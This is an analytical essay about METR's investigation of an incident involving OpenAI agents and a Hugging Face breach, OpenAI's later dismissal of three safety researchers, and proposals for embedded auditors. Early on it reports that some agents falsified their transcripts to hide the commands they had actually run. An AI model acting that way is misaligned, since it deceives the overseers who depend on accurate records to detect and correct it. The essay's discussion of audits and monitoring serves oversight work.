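The second and third visits happened because the first set of records was incomplete. OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR tested their coverage by picking messages at random and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. Of 15 messages related to Hugging Face, it could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and invited METR back to read about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR had already seen. In the combined set, METR traced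 93 of 100 random messages to the agent that wrote them, and probably traced six more.

The fuller set of transcripts changed the findings. On the third visit, METR discovered that some agents had falsified their transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. It estimated that about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsifications, all of them small experiments. An evaluator who reads only the transcripts a company selects could easily miss this. An evaluator who suspected tampering would also want the underlying system records, which METR could request but not search directly.

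METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. Ordinary evaluations are the reverse, since the tester can question the model but sees little else. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send questions will miss faults, and that they also need to examine a model's internal workings and the records of how the developer built and tested it. METR's experience supports the need for records. But OpenAI wanted to keep those records secret more than anything else, and it redacted some figures about the transcripts and the agents to protect its intellectual property.

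#### What METR could publish

METR submitted its drafts to OpenAI, which replied with redactions and comments over several rounds. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions. The report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account, which METR had not seen in advance.

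METR admitted, as it did in its Frontier Risk Report, that its wish to keep developers cooperating had influenced its drafting and redaction. OpenAI deserves credit for its cooperation, because METR had offered to publish with the incomplete records and OpenAI eventually supplied far more.

Others thought the terms too narrow. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had asked OpenAI for information about the breach. According to his follow-up letter, the company's reply pointed to METR's assessment, among other documents. On 2 September Casar wrote that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation and that OpenAI had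 failed to release the logs he wanted (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). His complaint is fair even if METR's work was good, because a company can answer a broad question from Congress by citing a narrow inquiry whose limits it helped to set.

### The dismissals

On 12 September Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies' commitments included working with an outside auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". Two days later, OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, according to Koch (2026) in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. Koch wrote this commentary with Amber Scorah and Alex Turner. All three campaign for or support whistleblowers, so they are not neutral.

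The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, studied misaligned behaviour and had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*, 2026). It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

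On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they had acted within their jobs and "the working norms of the time", and that their abrupt removal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to do three things:

- keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR
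- stop developing models in ways that make their reasoning harder to monitor
- state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the violations with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

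More details emerged later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, were set to delete messages automatically. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that they deny wrongdoing.

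On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer, and OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly.

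### Three separate allegations

OpenAI has defended the dismissals as a group, but the reasons the researchers say they received differ. Only Korbak's and Balesni's concern outside organisations.

#### Korbak and METR

Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it had dismissed him "because of the way I communicated with METR". He replied that talking to METR was his job. Both accounts could be accurate, although OpenAI's refusal to link the dismissals to METR seems to contradict his. "The way" might refer to a messaging app or to a subject outside the agreement, and OpenAI could object to either without objecting to METR.

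Korbak and his colleagues write that the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time", while OpenAI says the policies were clear. Both may be right, because OpenAI may have had a clear general ban on sharing secrets but only a vague exception for the investigation. Settling the matter would require the agreement with METR, the policies in force on each date, and the messages themselves.

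In August Greenblatt was one of METR's three authorised investigators, but he was also a researcher at another organisation. A message to him about the transcripts could have been part of the inquiry, but telling him about the design of an unreleased model would probably have been a leak.

#### Balesni and the agreement between companies

Balesni was trying to persuade AI companies to commit jointly to keeping their models' written reasoning readable, so that people could check it for signs of bad behaviour. According to Koch, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

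If that is accurate, senior people knew broadly what he was doing. But the letter refers only to an "understanding" that they supported the work, and an executive can support a project without approving every document. Outsiders have not seen what Balesni shared, so they cannot tell whether he removed enough. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI objected to particular facts or only to how much he talked, which would be a much weaker reason.

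#### Wang and the executive's email

Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not, and the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access.

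This should be the easiest of the three cases to check, though neither side has published the relevant records. Requests to IT and messages to executives normally leave dated records, and the mail system may show how many of the executive's emails she opened. If the records match her account, she appears to have reported a fault in OpenAI's access controls. OpenAI's case is much stronger if they show that she opened many messages over several weeks.

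#### The deleted messages

People can have innocent reasons to delete messages automatically, such as limiting what a thief could read on a stolen phone. But deletion also removes evidence that could show whether a conversation stayed within its limits. If OpenAI required staff to keep records of contacts with evaluators, using automatic deletion may have broken that rule, whatever the messages contained. Without such a requirement, its use is only weak evidence of wrongdoing.

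The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak's denial can hardly be literally true, because his job was to help investigators who were reading confidential transcripts. He presumably means that he shared nothing without authorisation, so whether his claim is true depends on what OpenAI had authorised.

#### What the timing suggests

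Suspicion of retaliation is understandable because the three had pressed for more outside scrutiny and OpenAI dismissed them days after endorsing it. The timing also fits an ordinary leak investigation. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, had published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, so OpenAI had good reason to look for a source. The three deny being the source and say the article damaged their own work. They also say that rumours accuse them of sharing a memo meant for the board, and that OpenAI never raised this accusation with them.

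OpenAI had been in a very similar dispute over dismissals before. In 2024 Woo and Palazzolo reported that it had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had shown outside researchers a document on safety and security, and that doing so was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He also said OpenAI had told him that an earlier security memo he sent to the board was a major reason for his dismissal. Zvi writes in *OpenAI #8* that the only confidential item OpenAI identified in the shared document was a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, which matched a goal the company had already made public.

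This account is mostly Aschenbrenner's, and it does not show that OpenAI treated anyone unfairly in 2026. But OpenAI had more than two years to write down what its safety staff may share with outside researchers. If the 2026 rules were as clear as the company says, it could publish the relevant passages without revealing any secret.

### Whether better safeguards would have changed the outcome

Written approval rules would probably have helped Korbak and Balesni most. With a list of permitted subjects and a named approver, Korbak would have known before answering whether a question fell within the inquiry. Balesni would have had a yes or no for each document instead of a general impression of support. Such rules would not stop a company from dismissing someone it wanted to get rid of, but the company would have to name the rule the person broke. They would not have helped Wang, who needed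 the IT department to remove her access when she asked.

A redaction reviewer could have helped Balesni in particular. Both he and Aschenbrenner say they removed the sensitive details themselves, and OpenAI disagreed only afterwards. If a reviewer authorized by the company had approved the documents, OpenAI could hardly have called sharing them misconduct. But nobody can redact a conversation in advance. Korbak was answering questions during a fast investigation, and having a reviewer clear every sentence would have stopped it.

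Legal protection for reports made as part of one's job would have helped the researchers less than it might seem, because neither California's statutes nor the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports to an outside evaluator. The statutes also fit the researchers' defence poorly, since Korbak and Balesni say they were following their instructions, while a whistleblower usually argues that she was right to go outside hers.

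Congress or California could close this gap by protecting good-faith communication with an evaluator the company has invited, on subjects within the agreed scope. The law could use the same burden of proof as SB 53. It might not have saved anyone's job at OpenAI, but it would have given Korbak a way to make the company state its reasons before a judge, who could examine the secret documents privately.

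### Why staff may hold back from auditors

An employee gains nothing personally by answering an auditor fully, and she may lose her job if she misjudges the limits on sharing, so the safest course is to answer only the exact question. Wang publicly warned that anyone still at OpenAI who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why".

Nobody has published a measurement of whether OpenAI's staff have become more cautious, and the three have an obvious interest in saying that they have. Research on ordinary workplaces makes the claim plausible. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports that 85 per cent of the 40 employees interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen in a bad light. The study was small and looked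 at speaking to managers, not auditors, but an employee who speaks to an auditor also has to expect that her manager will hear of it.

Caution of this kind could weaken an audit even if no one lied. METR could request more records from OpenAI only if it knew or guessed they existed. It learned how OpenAI had built the datasets partly by asking researchers, whom it described as forthcoming. If the researchers had answered each question narrowly, METR might have taken longer to discover how much was missing.

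A company could reduce employees' fear of dismissal by promising in writing that an honest mistake in answering an invited auditor will lead to a correction, not dismissal. The promise should not cover handing over model weights, taking payment or deliberately concealing a contact. OpenAI could also assign several researchers to deal with METR together, so that no single person bears all the risk of a misjudged answer.

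### Embedded auditors

Auditors who work inside a company for months would avoid some of the problems METR had. They would know before an incident which records exist, and staff could speak to them without contacting anyone outside the building. If such auditors had been at OpenAI in the spring of 2026, the two employees worried about monitoring might have had someone independent to tell before the breach.

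Each auditor is another insider whom a thief could bribe or deceive, but the added risk to the weights can be small because auditors can question a model and read its records without being able to copy it. If three auditors needed to work directly with the weights, they would take up 6 per cent of the 50 places RAND allows at its third security level. Auditors should go through the same screening and monitoring as staff, except that the company should not be able to read their notes or see which employees they meet.

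Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and a person with employee-like access to all four would know more about their methods than almost any employee of one. She could accidentally reveal something useful to a competitor by asking an unusually well-informed question. Evaluators could limit this risk by assigning a separate team to each company and making people wait before they move between teams, but separate teams cost more and have a harder time noticing a danger that several companies share.

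The more serious weakness is that sharing depends on the company's consent. Altman's "great idea" is not a contract, and even a signed agreement can expire. Koch and his co-authors argue that under a voluntary system a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, similarly concludes that for now the companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That goes slightly too far, since Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI did and journalists uncovered others, but it is true of incidents that never leave a company's own computers.

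The LessWrong commenter suggested a law that would compel access once an incident passes a set level of severity. The access would be like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. The European Commission already has comparable powers over models covered by the AI Act. Such a legal power would suit serious incidents, while embedded auditors could handle everyday questions, for which a government inspector would usually arrive too late.

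Until American law requires access, the contract has to discourage the company from withdrawing it. The contract could run for a fixed term, pay the auditors from a fund the company doesn't control, and let them publish their disagreements without the company's approval, after removing secrets and hazardous details. It should also let them announce that their access has ended or narrowed, which would reveal no secrets and would show regulators where to start asking questions.
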